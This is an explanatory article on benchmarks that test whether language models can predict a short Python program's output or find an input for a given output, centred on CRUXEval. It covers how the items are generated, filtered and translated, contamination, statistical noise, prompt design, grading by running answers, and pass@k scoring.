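# Testing language models on program execution: predicting outputs, finding inputs, and what the scores measure

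## What it means to predict a program's output or find its input

Program-execution benchmarks test whether a language model, a system trained to continue text, can read a short computer program and answer a question about what happens when the program runs. The model must either predict what the program returns for a given input or find an input that would produce a given return value. It works from the program's text alone and cannot run any code. Researchers use these tests to find out whether models that write code can also follow it. The usual reference point, *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, January 2024), tested twenty models on both tasks using the same 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long.

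Their first sample, with its variables renamed, is this function:

```python
def f(s):
    t = s.rstrip("a")
    s = t.rstrip("e")
    return s
```

Python's `rstrip` removes a given character from the end of a string until it reaches a different one. So the function strips any a's from the end, then any e's from the end of what is left.

The input "xxxxaaee" ends in e, so `rstrip("a")` removes nothing. `rstrip("e")` then removes the two e's, and the function returns "xxxxaa". The a's are now at the end, but the line that removes them has already run. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, answered "xxxx", which is what the function would return if its two stripping lines were in the opposite order.

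The reverse task is to find an input for which `f` returns "xxxxaa". The string "xxxxaa" itself fails because the first line of `f` strips the a's from the end and leaves "xxxx", so the input needs an e after those a's. "xxxxaae" works, and so does "xxxxaaea", which loses its last a in the first step and its e in the second. GPT-4 correctly answered "xxxxaae".

GPT-4 answered only one of the two questions about these three lines correctly, and its answers are inconsistent with each other. It is hard to think of an interpretation of the function under which "xxxxaaee" gives "xxxx" while "xxxxaae" gives "xxxxaa".

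### The two tasks

Write P for a program, x for an input and P(x) for what the program returns.

- **Output prediction** (forward): given (P, x), state P(x).
- **Input prediction** (backward): given (P, y), state any x for which P(x) = y.

An input that produces y is a preimage of y. The backward task is to find any preimage, because an output may have many, as "xxxxaa" does. A given y may also have none. For example, `f` can never return a string that ends in e, because its last line would have removed that e. Benchmark designers avoid impossible items by running P on some input first and using the result as y. The notation assumes that the same input always gives the same output, and Gu and colleagues kept only functions that behave this way.

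Some papers use other names for these tasks. *More* (2026), a paper on training models with such exercises, calls output prediction "deduction" and input prediction "abduction", which means reasoning from a result back to something that would explain it. *ReMind* (2025) calls output prediction "deductive code reasoning" and specifies that the model has no access to an execution environment.

### What happens when a program runs

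A program's semantics are what it does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. Even in ordinary software, code can behave differently from how its text suggests. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes two fixes for the way Django, a Python web framework, prints two-digit years. One of them calls a function named `format`. A model reasoning freely assumed this was Python's built-in `format` and judged the two fixes equivalent. But Django's date module defines its own `format`, which expects a date, and the fix passes it a number, so it crashes.

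The program state is the values of all variables at one moment of a run. An execution trace is the sequence of statements that the run executes, with the state at each step. For the sample function and the input "xxxxaaee", it looks like this:

| Statement executed | `s` afterwards | `t` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| call of `f` | "xxxxaaee" | not yet set |
| `t = s.rstrip("a")` | "xxxxaaee" | "xxxxaaee" |
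| `s = t.rstrip("e")` | "xxxxaa" | "xxxxaaee" |
| `return s` | returns "xxxxaa" | |

A model may write out something like this table before it answers, in prose or in code. Such intermediate reasoning is called a chain of thought. In January 2024, it raised GPT-4's output-prediction score on CRUXEval from 63% to about 82%. Newer models have a reasoning setting that lets users choose how much the model reasons before answering, from off to high, and a score is very hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), researchers at the company Intent Computing and two American universities gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks at two settings. It answered 74.8% correctly at high and 25.2% at its lowest setting.

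### From *Learning to Execute* to CRUXEval

The forward question is older than large language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent neural network, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read, to predict what small Python programs print. One program sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The programs took no input because every number was in the text, and each printed a single integer. Zaremba and Sutskever scored each digit with the correct earlier digits already supplied, so an error in the first digit did not affect the second. They warned that accuracy would almost surely be lower without this help. They used the task to study how much this type of network could learn, not to measure its other coding skills, since it had none.

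By 2021, general models could write programs, and researchers began using the same task, predicting a program's output, to test them. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models "understand the underlying semantic state of the code they are synthesizing". They argued that code suits this question because what a program returns specifies its meaning exactly. They asked a 137-billion-parameter Google model to predict a correct program's output on a test input. The model was right 16.4% of the time when given only the code and 27.2% of the time when given only two input-output examples. No combination of code, examples and description exceeded 29%.

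That is a strange result, because the code settles the answer and the examples only hint at it. Austin and colleagues concluded that the models were in some sense not really "reading" the source. When they demanded correct results on two inputs instead of one, the code-only score fell to 8.6%. Yet the model could write a working solution to about 60% of the problems in the same collection. (The comparison is a little unfair, since it had 80 tries at writing each solution and one at predicting each result.)

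*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with the earlier study, concludes that because models cannot predict what code will do, they "do not seem to accurately represent the semantics of the code they write". But the researchers suspected that the models failed partly because of how the task was posed. A model that must give the result at once has a fixed amount of computation, however long the program runs. So they trained the model to first write out the trace, with each executed line followed by the values of the local variables, in what they called a scratchpad. On small synthetic programs, this raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%.

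Human-written programs were harder. With only 374 training problems, the scratchpad model did worse than the model that answered directly. When trained on far more traces, it correctly predicted the results on all three test inputs for 26.6% of problems. For about nine in ten of those problems (24.6% overall), it also got every step of all three traces right. These figures cover only the 212 of 500 test problems whose traces were short enough for the model to write out.

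*Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) posed a form of the backward question two and a half years before CRUXEval, whose input half Gu and colleagues call the first test of input prediction by code models. It is a collection of Python functions, and for each one the solver must find an input that makes it return True. One function returns True for any list of ten integers in which the fourth item occurs exactly twice. The shortest version of the prompt gave the model the function followed by an unfinished line, `assert True == f(`, to complete. This is input prediction with y fixed at True. Any other backward item can be turned into such a puzzle by wrapping the program in a check that P(x) equals y.

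Schuster and colleagues, however, wanted to test problem-solving, and their puzzles range from reversing a string to factoring large numbers. A model can interpret a factoring puzzle correctly and still be unable to solve it. CRUXEval's new contribution seems to have been testing models on both finding inputs and predicting outputs for the same short, simple functions, which return many kinds of values.

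Gu and colleagues built CRUXEval because they had doubts about HumanEval, a 164-problem test of code writing on which models were scoring high. Their conference slides asked, "Do LLMs solve HumanEval like us?" A person who can write a short function can normally also work out what it returns, but it was unclear whether a model could. GPT-4's scores from that time don't show how well current models do. In September 2025, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team reported in *CWM* that an open model with 32 billion parameters answered 94.3% of CRUXEval's output questions correctly.

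### Why ask a model when an interpreter gives the answer

An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, computes a program's output almost instantly and without error. It cannot find an input for a given output by itself, because it only runs programs forwards, but it can check candidates, so a model with an interpreter can keep trying inputs until one works. Gu and colleagues raise and accept this objection to testing models on these tasks, but they reply that a good code model should still understand and follow code about as well as a strong programmer does. They do not expect a model to replace an interpreter on complicated programs, and they kept their functions simple enough for a computer science graduate to work out without notes.

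This argument is rather thin, because it describes what a good model ought to be able to do but not what goes wrong if it can't. For anyone who just wants a program's output, running the program is better than asking a model to simulate it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the options on 40 algorithmic tasks in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* Writing code and running it beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote the code and then simulated it, the advantage over reasoning in words shrank to 0.15 points.

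The objection has also become stronger as models have come to be used in coding agents, which give the model a command line, an interpreter and a debugger. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku*, an agent can get every answer these benchmarks require with a few tool calls, without understanding the program. They consider CRUXEval and similar benchmarks still valuable for "bare models" but unsuitable for agents. They instead propose a program with blanks, which the solver must fill so that the finished program follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed value. The agent can't run the program until it has proposed a way to fill the blanks. In September 2026, the best of five frontier models, working as agents with tools, solved 54% of the largest puzzles.

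The later argument for testing a model without its tools is better than the original reply, because it explains how such a test helps with diagnosis. An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the surrounding software that supplies context, runs code and organises retries. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* therefore switches off tools, retrieval and code execution to see which questions about a run the model can answer before it gets any feedback.

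Running the code can also be impractical or impossible. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, mention the work of setting up environments and dependencies, the need to isolate untrusted code, fragments that do not run at all, and machine-learning jobs that take up to nine hours. They trained models to predict the results of running the models' own draft solutions and to use those predictions to choose among the drafts. Ugare and Chandra want judgements about unexecuted code for reviewing changes and for training feedback that takes fewer resources. *CWM* suggests a future use for the backward direction, a debugger that would predict which inputs bring a program to a chosen state, but does not report results for one.

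### What a right answer is evidence of

A benchmark's author already knows the answer to each item, so an item is useful only for what it reveals about the model. The central question about these tests is whether a correct answer shows that the model represents what the program does. A model does so, in the sense used here, if something in its internal processing or written reasoning stands for the program's state and changes as that state changes in the real run. Such a model should be able to handle a new input to the same program and should give a different answer when an edit changes what the program does.

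The sample function shows why one correct answer does not establish this. A careless reader might think that `f` removes all trailing a's and e's, in any order. This reader would wrongly answer "xxxx" for "xxxxaaee", as GPT-4 did, but would get "xxxxeeaa" right with the same answer. The backward item is open to a different shortcut. A solver who looked only at the last stripping line would add an e to the end of "xxxxaa" and reach GPT-4's correct answer without considering the first line. The answer alone does not show whether GPT-4 took this shortcut.

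*StepCodeReasoner* (2026), which proposes a training method that checks each intermediate state, calls this "right answer, wrong logic". Ugare and Chandra concede that it can happen in their test, where the model only has to classify two fixes as equivalent or not.

Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. The scratchpad results of Nye and colleagues imply that some earlier failures occurred because models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Gu and colleagues print a case in which GPT-4 had the right idea about a function but joined two strings incorrectly. How much any single answer proves depends on how many mistaken readings of the program would have led to the same answer. The test's author can partly control this by choosing the programs and inputs.

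## How to build the test programs

Writing hundreds of test programs by hand is slow, and it is hard to guess which ones a model will get wrong. Gu and colleagues had trouble inventing examples that GPT-4 would fail consistently, but it often failed on ordinary programs picked at random. So they had a model write many programs, ran them to get the outputs, filtered out unsuitable programs and drew 800 at random from the rest.

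### Generating functions and inputs

Gu and colleagues used Code Llama, Meta's open code-writing model with 34 billion parameters, to write all the functions and inputs. Each prompt gave the model the name of one built-in Python method, such as `str.zfill`, which pads a string with zeros. The model had to write a function that used the method and five inputs to try. The prompts covered 69 methods: 47 for strings, 11 for lists and 11 for dictionaries, which map keys to values. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input-output pairs. Gu and colleagues ran the functions to get the outputs, so the answers are correct even for problems Code Llama could not have solved.

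They also tried Python's `operator` methods, because they had seen GPT-4 mistake `^` for the power operator (in Python it compares two numbers bit by bit). Most of the resulting functions were trivial or heavy on calculation, so they left these functions out.

Each prompt also contained two worked examples, one with a string method and one with a list method. When every prompt used the same pair, the model soon began to repeat itself, and about 60,000 generations contained only about 5,000 different functions. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote ten examples, five of each type, which gave 25 possible pairs. If they used the pairs equally, each pair accounted for only about 4,000 of the 102,000 functions.

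The generator may also copy examples from its prompt. One of the two sample problems on the paper's first page matches one of the ten handwritten examples in the prompt, including the input. Unless the paper includes that problem only as an illustration, the generator copied it from the prompt and the copy passed every filter. Anyone reusing the recipe can catch such copies by comparing the surviving functions with the handwritten examples as well as with each other.

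The inputs in the worked examples are mostly strings like "anfsoixz" rather than common words. Gu and colleagues report that this made the benchmark significantly harder, though they don't say by how much. The likely reason is that a model has seen many similar results for familiar strings, so it can guess what happens to them without following the code.

Naming a method in the prompt only weakly controlled what the model wrote. Code Llama didn't use the named method about 30% of the time, and common methods also appeared in functions written for other prompts. The final benchmark has 35 items that use `list.insert` and only five that use `str.lstrip`. Scores for single methods therefore mean little. For example, GPT-4, answering directly, got every output question involving `str.center` wrong, but there were only eight.

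### What the filters remove

To keep the problems solvable in about a minute without notes, Gu and colleagues required each function and its input to meet these conditions:

- The function is 75 to 300 characters long, has valid syntax and uses all its arguments.
- It uses no floating-point numbers (numbers with a decimal part), true division or exponentials. Every other integer operation has at least one argument no larger than 3, and every string or list operation has at least one argument of length 3 or less.
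- It finishes within two seconds without an uncaught error.
- It has no imports, no randomness and no side effects, such as waiting for keyboard input, and it always returns the same output for the same input.

The limits on arithmetic allow `n + 2` but not `47 * 86`, so a wrong answer is less likely to be just a slip in calculation. The limit on strings serves the same purpose. The sample function with the two `rstrip` lines passes because the arguments "a" and "e" are each one character long. Requiring the same output every time rules out functions that depend on the order of a Python set, which can change between runs. Without that rule, a model could follow the code correctly and still be marked wrong.

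Choices like these strongly affect scores. In an early trial with a different prompt and much looser filters, Code Llama 34B answered 29.9% of input questions and 25.4% of output questions correctly on programs it had written. On the final benchmark, it scored 46.5% and 41.1%. Since the prompt changed too, it isn't clear how much of the roughly 16-point rise came from the filters.

Gu and colleagues looked at 22 problems on which GPT-4, reasoning in writing, failed all ten attempts both at predicting the output and at finding an input. Most were as simple as intended, but four were unsuitable: two required counting to around 30, and two required working through several iterations of a loop.

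The filters also keep items whose output can be copied from the input. *CRUXEval-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) examined the 128 Python output questions that phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, answered correctly on a 500-item subset. About 40% of them could be answered with very little reasoning by copying from the input, as when `f("zej", "owc")` returns "zej". A builder could remove many of these items automatically by checking whether the output equals one of the arguments.

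The filters also limit what a score covers. A high score on CRUXEval is not direct evidence that a model can handle code that uses libraries, files, decimal numbers or serious arithmetic. The runs are short. Nearly all take fewer than about 800 steps, where a step is roughly one elementary instruction that Python executes, though one outlier takes 3,175. The listed rules don't forbid classes, but the prompts ask about built-in types and the length limit is 300 characters, which leaves hardly any room for objects that carry their own data or for several functions that call one another. Other benchmarks take their items from real repositories or from programming contests with long inputs.

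### Does a model do better on programs it wrote?

Gu and colleagues worried that Code Llama 34B would have an unfair advantage on a benchmark it had written. In the early trial, they had four models write items and compared the scores. The first number in each cell is the percentage correct on input prediction, and the second is the percentage correct on output prediction.

| Items written by | Code Llama 13B | Code Llama 34B | GPT-3.5 |
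|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 28.1 / 28.4 | 33.8 / 29.2 | – |
| Code Llama 34B | 25.1 / 24.3 | 29.9 / 25.4 | 40.5 / 36.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.3 / 49.7 | 52.1 / 50.7 | 67.1 / 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 28.1 / 42.4 | 37.0 / 44.6 | – |

The models rank in the same order on every set of items, and Gu and colleagues conclude that a model gains no significant advantage from having written the items. This seems right for Code Llama 34B. On input prediction, it beat the smaller Code Llama model by less on the items it had written (4.8 points) than on the other three sets (5.7, 9.8 and 8.9 points).

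GPT-3.5 may have an advantage on items it wrote itself. It led Code Llama 34B by 10.6 points on input prediction and 11.2 on output prediction when Code Llama 34B wrote the items, and by 15.0 and 16.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote them. This doesn't prove an advantage, because GPT-3.5's items were also much easier for every model, which can widen a gap by itself. The table has no result for GPT-3.5 on GPT-4's items, which would have helped settle the question.

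The table clearly shows that the generator affects difficulty. Code Llama 34B's output prediction score was twice as high on items generated by GPT-3.5 as on its own. Gu and colleagues read some of the GPT-3.5 items and found that the inputs were easy to guess, more like "abcde" than "mai2!". Putting random-looking inputs in the worked examples did not help this time, which they blame on instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. A builder who has only instruction-tuned models could use a script to generate random inputs, although these may miss the interesting branches of a function.

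The model that generates the test items can change whether finding inputs or predicting outputs is easier. Code Llama 34B did better at finding inputs on items it had generated itself (29.9% against 25.4%), but better at predicting outputs on items generated by GPT-4 (44.6% against 37.0%).

### Choosing the number of items

A small benchmark is cheaper and faster to run, and HumanEval had succeeded with only 164 problems. But the smaller the test, the more its results depend on which items it includes. Gu and colleagues first built a set of about 1,700 items, then looked for the smallest number that would still rank models reliably.

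CRUXEval used the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary, to check whether 800 items were enough to tell models apart. One draws 800 items at random from the 1,700 available, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between two models' scores on them. After many draws, one counts how often the weaker model comes out ahead. A size of 800 was enough to separate Code Llama 34B from the 13B version, and Code Llama with a chain of thought from Code Llama without one. On output prediction, it also separated Code Llama 34B from DeepSeek Coder 33B.

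At that size, the choice of items contributes about 1.5 percentage points of noise to a model's score. Variation among the model's sampled answers to the same question contributes only about 0.2 points. These figures are standard errors, which measure how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get with unlimited similar items and answers.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources mathematically. (Wang is also one of CRUXEval's authors.) With N items and K answers per item, the standard error of a score is

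SE = √((V_items + V_answers / K) / N)

V_items measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and V_answers measures how much its answers vary on the same item. If each answer is either right or wrong and the model's average score is p, the two add up to p(1 − p).

For a score near 47% on 800 items, one answer per item gives a total standard error of about 1.8 points. If the choice of items contributes 1.5 points, the sampling of answers contributes about 0.9, because the two parts add as squares. Averaging ten answers per item would cut the 0.9 to 0.3, and averaging a hundred would cut it to 0.1. Gu and colleagues took ten answers per item from the GPT models and a hundred from the others, which helps explain their low sampling noise.

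Collecting more answers per item would not reduce the 1.5 points of noise that come from the choice of items. That requires more items, and using all 1,700 would have reduced the noise to about 1.0 points with twice the compute. Running the same 800 items five times and reporting the spread, as some evaluations do, would not measure this larger source of noise.

In the original results, Phind v2, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama 34B, scored 47.9% on input prediction, and Code Llama 34B scored 46.5%. The difference is 1.4 points, or about 11 items. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. By the usual convention, the difference would have to be more than 1.96 times its standard error, or about 4.2 points, to be significant, so these scores don't show that Phind v2 is better at input prediction.

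That threshold is stricter than it needs to be, because both models answered the same items. If an item is hard for both, including it lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. A paired comparison uses this by computing the difference on each item first:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the two models tend to fail on the same items, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise in the gap between their scores. This let Gu and colleagues show that DeepSeek Coder 33B, at 43.6%, was better at output prediction than Code Llama 34B, at 41.1%, even though the gap was only 2.5 points. For the 1.4-point gap between Phind v2 and Code Llama to be distinguishable from noise, their results on individual items would have to correlate at about 0.89.

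Leaderboards usually show only overall scores. Wang's rule of thumb for comparing them is that, when each model gives one answer per item, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). Near 47% on 800 items, two models need to be about 3.5 points apart, or two standard errors, to be told apart reliably. At the 94.3% that *CWM* reported for output prediction in 2025, the required gap is about 1.6 points, but a model with that score would miss only about 46 of the 800 items. Gu and colleagues chose 800 items for models that mostly scored below 50%.

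Wang also criticises the CRUXEval paper's paired error bars, which compare every model with Code Llama 34B. When two models resemble each other closely but both differ from Code Llama, the bars overstate the noise in comparing them. Wang's solution is to publish every model's result on every item, so that anyone can compare any pair.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, affects how much of the noise in a score comes from the choice of items and how much from the sampling of answers. On CRUXEval, Wang found that most of the noise came from the choice of items at a temperature of 0.2 and from the sampling of answers at 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. Taking several answers per item therefore reduces the noise much more at high temperatures.

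### Translating the items into other languages

Xu and colleagues translated CRUXEval's Python functions into 18 more languages, including C++, Java, Rust and Racket, to pose the same problem in each.

Xu and colleagues began by translating the first line of each Python function and its test. C++ and many other languages require a programmer to declare whether an argument is, say, a number or a string. Python does not, so they worked out the types from the test values and translated them by fixed rules. Some values, such as a list that mixes numbers and strings, have no easy counterpart in other languages. They turned everything in such a list into strings if the function still behaved the same, and otherwise dropped the benchmark item. Between 752 and 800 items remained in each language.

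GPT-3.5 Turbo then translated the body of each function. A program ran every translation against its test and sent failures back to the model once with the error message. DeepSeek Coder 33B then made up to 50 further rounds of attempts at the remaining functions. The repeated attempts helped most with less common languages. The number of working translations rose from 95 to 629 in D and from 658 to 748 in Ruby.

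Only 333 functions worked in all 18 languages. For those that had failed in just a few, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples of typical problems, such as list positions in Julia starting at 1 instead of 0. That raised the total to 462. They fixed the last 38 by hand to reach 500, although they describe the process as fully automated. It cost about $60 for the GPT models and took 72 hours on one graphics processor, whereas another group had spent $12,000 on human annotators for a multilingual benchmark.

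Each translation had to pass only one test, so it could behave differently from the original on other inputs. The item's answer key would still be correct, because the translated program returns that output for that input. But the two versions would no longer be quite the same problem, which weakens comparisons between languages. Scores on the 500 items also aren't comparable with scores on the original 800, because the 500 are the ones that translate well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that code translated from Python lacks features specific to the other languages.

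In 2024, GPT-4o's output-prediction scores ranged from 70.8% in Racket to 77.6% in JavaScript, with 75.4% in Python. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the differences between languages are too small to interpret.

Weaker models showed larger differences. Xu and colleagues describe phi-1.5 as trained only on English and Python. Of the 128 output questions it got right in Python, it also got 79 right in PHP but only 51 in Racket. One function sorts a list and returns the first three elements. For the list 5, 8, 1, 3, 0, the model correctly answered 0, 1, 3 in Python and PHP, but in Racket it answered 5, 8, 1, the first three elements of the unsorted list.

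A model may follow a Racket program correctly and still fail because it writes the resulting list in Python's notation, which Racket rejects. A score in an unfamiliar language therefore partly measures whether the model can write values in that language.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether models have an unfair advantage on programs they translated themselves. On input prediction in C++, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 76.3% with its own translations, and 75.6% and 76.3% with those of two other models. In Racket it scored 82.0% with its own translations, against 77.2% and 78.6% with the others, but there were only 206 items and the advantage did not appear in output prediction.

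### Producing fresh items

CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and its items may now be in the training data of many models. This is called contamination, and it means a model may have memorized the answers. The CRUXEval-X leaderboard relies on model providers to avoid contamination, which offers little protection because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models.

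Making new items is safer, and the recipe makes this easy. Gu and colleagues point out that others can use it to build harder benchmarks as models improve. A builder would write new worked examples, generate and filter a new set of functions, and remove any that match published ones. It is also worth testing a few models on both the old and the new items. If one model's score drops much more than the others' on the new set, that model may have memorised part of the old one.

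Reusing old functions with new inputs takes less work but protects less against contamination, since the functions may have been in the model's training data. How much this raises the model's score is uncertain. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on a mixture in which half the samples were the benchmark's own functions with different inputs, and its accuracy on the test inputs did not rise above 70%. A current model might learn more from the same exposure.

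Translating a Python program into another language does not make it a fresh test item. Xu and colleagues found only 0.8% overlap between their programs and The Stack v2, a huge collection of GitHub code, so few of the translations were already there. But each translation keeps the input and output of the Python original, and a model that has memorized that pair could answer correctly in any of the 19 languages.

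## How to ask the question and grade the answer

The tester turns a benchmark item into a question by hiding either the input or the output and asking the model to supply it. The wording of the question and the rules for accepting an answer can change the score by several points for the same model and items.

### What the prompts contain

Gu and colleagues wrote both questions as Python assertions. An assertion is a line that checks a condition, here that two values are equal, and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer at once, the prompt ended with an unfinished assertion for the model to complete. For the sample function with the two `rstrip` lines, the last line would be one of these:

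```python
assert f("xxxxaaee") ==     # output prediction
assert "xxxxaa" == f(       # input prediction
```

In the input-prediction line, the output comes first so that the gap falls at the end, where a model that writes from left to right can fill it. (This order can matter: models that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned on one order did worse when tested on the other.)

The instructions above the function prevent some misunderstandings. In the output prompt, the model was told that the code "may contain errors" and was asked for the result of running it anyway. Without that warning, a model might report what the programmer apparently intended. In the input prompt, the model was told that several answers might be possible and that any one would do. Otherwise, it might list several inputs or reply that the question has no unique answer.

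To let the models reason first, Gu and colleagues replaced the missing value with `??`, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and told the models to write the final answer between opening and closing tags. The tags let the grading program separate the answer from the intermediate values, of which a chain of thought may mention a dozen. In input prediction, the answer had to be a complete call, such as `f("xxxxaae")`, so that the grader could run it unchanged.

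The prompts for the open models also included worked examples, because without them many of the models gave answers that were hard for a program to read. In one example for input prediction, the task is to find two strings that a function will join into "banana", and the answer given is "ba" and "nana". Any other split would also be correct, which shows the model that it doesn't need to find one particular input. The GPT models got no examples. Gu and colleagues tried several prompts with examples on a random subset of the items, and the GPT scores fell. They also wrote a separate output prediction prompt for Phind, which tended to start explaining before completing the assertion.

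These choices are defensible, but they mean that GPT-4 and Code Llama were not asked quite the same question, so part of the gap between their scores could come from the prompts.

One of the prompts for the open models includes the instruction to "think step by step before arriving at an answer", but it ends with the opening answer tag, so the model has to write the answer immediately. Gu and colleagues rightly count the resulting scores as being without a chain of thought. When classifying a published score, checking where the prompt ends is safer than relying on its instructions. For newer models, one also needs to know the reasoning setting, since the model may reason before its visible reply begins.

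### Why the grader should run the answer

The simplest grader compares the model's answer with the stored one, character by character. This doesn't work for input prediction, because inputs other than the stored one may produce the same output. Gu and colleagues put the model's answer into the assertion and run it. A predicted input is correct if `assert f(answer) == output` passes, and a predicted output is correct if `assert f(input) == answer` passes.

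Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, give an example from Avatar, a collection of human-written programs that solve algorithmic problems. With its variables renamed and its first loop shortened, the program is:

```python
candles, needed = map(int, input().split())
hours = stubs = 0
for _ in range(candles):
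    hours += 1
    stubs += 1
while stubs // needed != 0:
    hours += 1
    stubs = stubs - needed + 1
print(hours)
```

The program prints 80 on the stored input, "80 970". When asked for an input that makes it print 80, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini all answered "54 3".

With the new names, the program reads as a puzzle about candles. Each candle burns for an hour and leaves a stub, and `needed` stubs make one new candle. The first loop burns the original candles. Each pass of the second loop uses up `needed` stubs to make a new candle, which burns for an hour and leaves one more stub.

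With "80 970", the first loop runs 80 times, so `hours` and `stubs` both reach 80. A new candle takes 970 stubs, and `80 // 970` (division without the remainder) is 0, so the second loop never starts and the program prints 80.

With "54 3", the first loop runs 54 times and leaves `hours` and `stubs` at 54. Each pass of the second loop adds 1 to `hours` and subtracts 2 from `stubs`, because each new candle uses three stubs and leaves one. After 26 passes, `stubs` is 2, which is too few for another candle, so `hours` ends at 54 + 26 = 80.

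So both inputs print 80, and a grader that compared strings would mark a correct answer wrong. The printed explanation of this example reverses the condition of the second loop, but the code and the result are right. Four models chose "54 3", which is odd because "80 81" also works and seems easier to find. They may have seen "54 3" before, perhaps as a test case for the original problem.

Liu and colleagues found that when models reasoned more, they more often gave correct inputs that differed from the reference input. String matching would mark these inputs wrong, so it would lower scores more when models reason more and understate how much reasoning helps.

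An output prediction question has one correct value, but a model can write it in many ways. `[1,2]` and `[1, 2]` are the same list in Python, and a string is the same in single or double quotes. These differences don't affect the score if the grader runs the assertion.

A grader that runs a model's answers needs a time limit, because some answers make the function run forever. One function that Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4 takes a text and a speaker's name, and keeps removing the name from the start of the text until the text no longer begins with it. GPT-4 had to find an input that makes the function return a certain sentence, and it answered with the sentence itself and an empty name. Removing an empty name leaves the sentence unchanged, but in Python every text begins with the empty string, so the loop never ends. The grader should also run answers in an isolated environment, because a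 model could write harmful code where a value should be.

In output prediction, the grader should accept only plain values. Otherwise a model could answer `f("xxxxaaee")`, and the grader would compare the function's result with itself and mark the answer correct. Python's `==` can also treat values of different types as equal. For example, `1 == True` holds, so a model that answers `1` gets credit when the function returns `True`. The grader can compare types as well if this difference matters.

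It is worth running every stored answer through the grader before testing any model. In one GPT-4 failure that Gu and colleagues print, the correct output is listed as the string '5', but the function returns the number 5. This is probably a slip in the paper, but if the benchmark had the same error, the grader would reject every correct answer to that item.

When a program prints text instead of returning a value, graders need a rule for comparing the predicted text with the actual output. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* ignored differences in spacing for most contest programs, but required every byte to match for a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. If the researchers had instead trimmed the spaces around every answer and then required an exact match, they would have rejected 12 of the contest answers they accepted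 and accepted five of the NetworkX answers they rejected.

That is very little next to the study's 4,361 correct answers. But all the models together got only six NetworkX answers right, so five more would have nearly doubled that number.

### Scoring several attempts at one item

A model that chooses its words partly at random may get an item right once and wrong the next time. The usual way to score repeated attempts is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The tester collects n answers to an item, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

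pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to an item and three are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those sets contain only wrong answers. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.3 here. Even one correct answer in ten gives a pass@5 of 0.5.

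The formula with combinations is right on average. A simpler method takes 0.3 as the model's chance of success and computes 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. Its results are too low on average because it treats an estimate from ten answers as the true chance.

Pass@5 is misleading when an output can take only two values, such as True and False. A model that picks between the two at random with equal probability scores 50% on pass@1 on average, but about 97% on pass@5, because the chance that five independent guesses include the right answer is 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32. A model that always gets the same 70% of items right and the other 30% wrong scores 70% on both measures, so pass@5 ranks it below random guessing.

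Gu and colleagues show two items of this kind that GPT-4 consistently got wrong, even with a chain of thought. In one, the function returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1000 and "Not found" for all others. It also has a redundant check that excludes 6174 from that range. Given 6173, GPT-4 concluded that the number is not less than 1000 but still answered "Half Life". Other models sometimes got these items right, but that could be luck because there are only two possible answers.

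In the same study, GPT-3.5 with a chain of thought and GPT-4 without one were practically tied on pass@1 for output prediction, at 63.3% and 63.4%, but GPT-3.5 led on pass@5 by 81.2% to 68.7%. Gu and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, which gives it more chances to find the right one. They also used a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@5, so the two scores come from different sets of answers.

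Counting the items that a model never solves has a similar weakness, because the count depends on the number of attempts. By this measure, GPT-4 without a chain of thought did worse than Code Llama 34B. But Gu and colleagues took ten times as many answers per item from Code Llama as from the GPT models, so the comparison favors Code Llama unless they corrected for the difference.

Pass@5 is useful for input prediction because it estimates how often a model with an interpreter would find a working input in five tries. It has no such use for output prediction, because checking five predicted outputs means running the program, which gives the answer anyway. Pass@1 is therefore the better main score for output prediction.

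### Missing and unreadable answers

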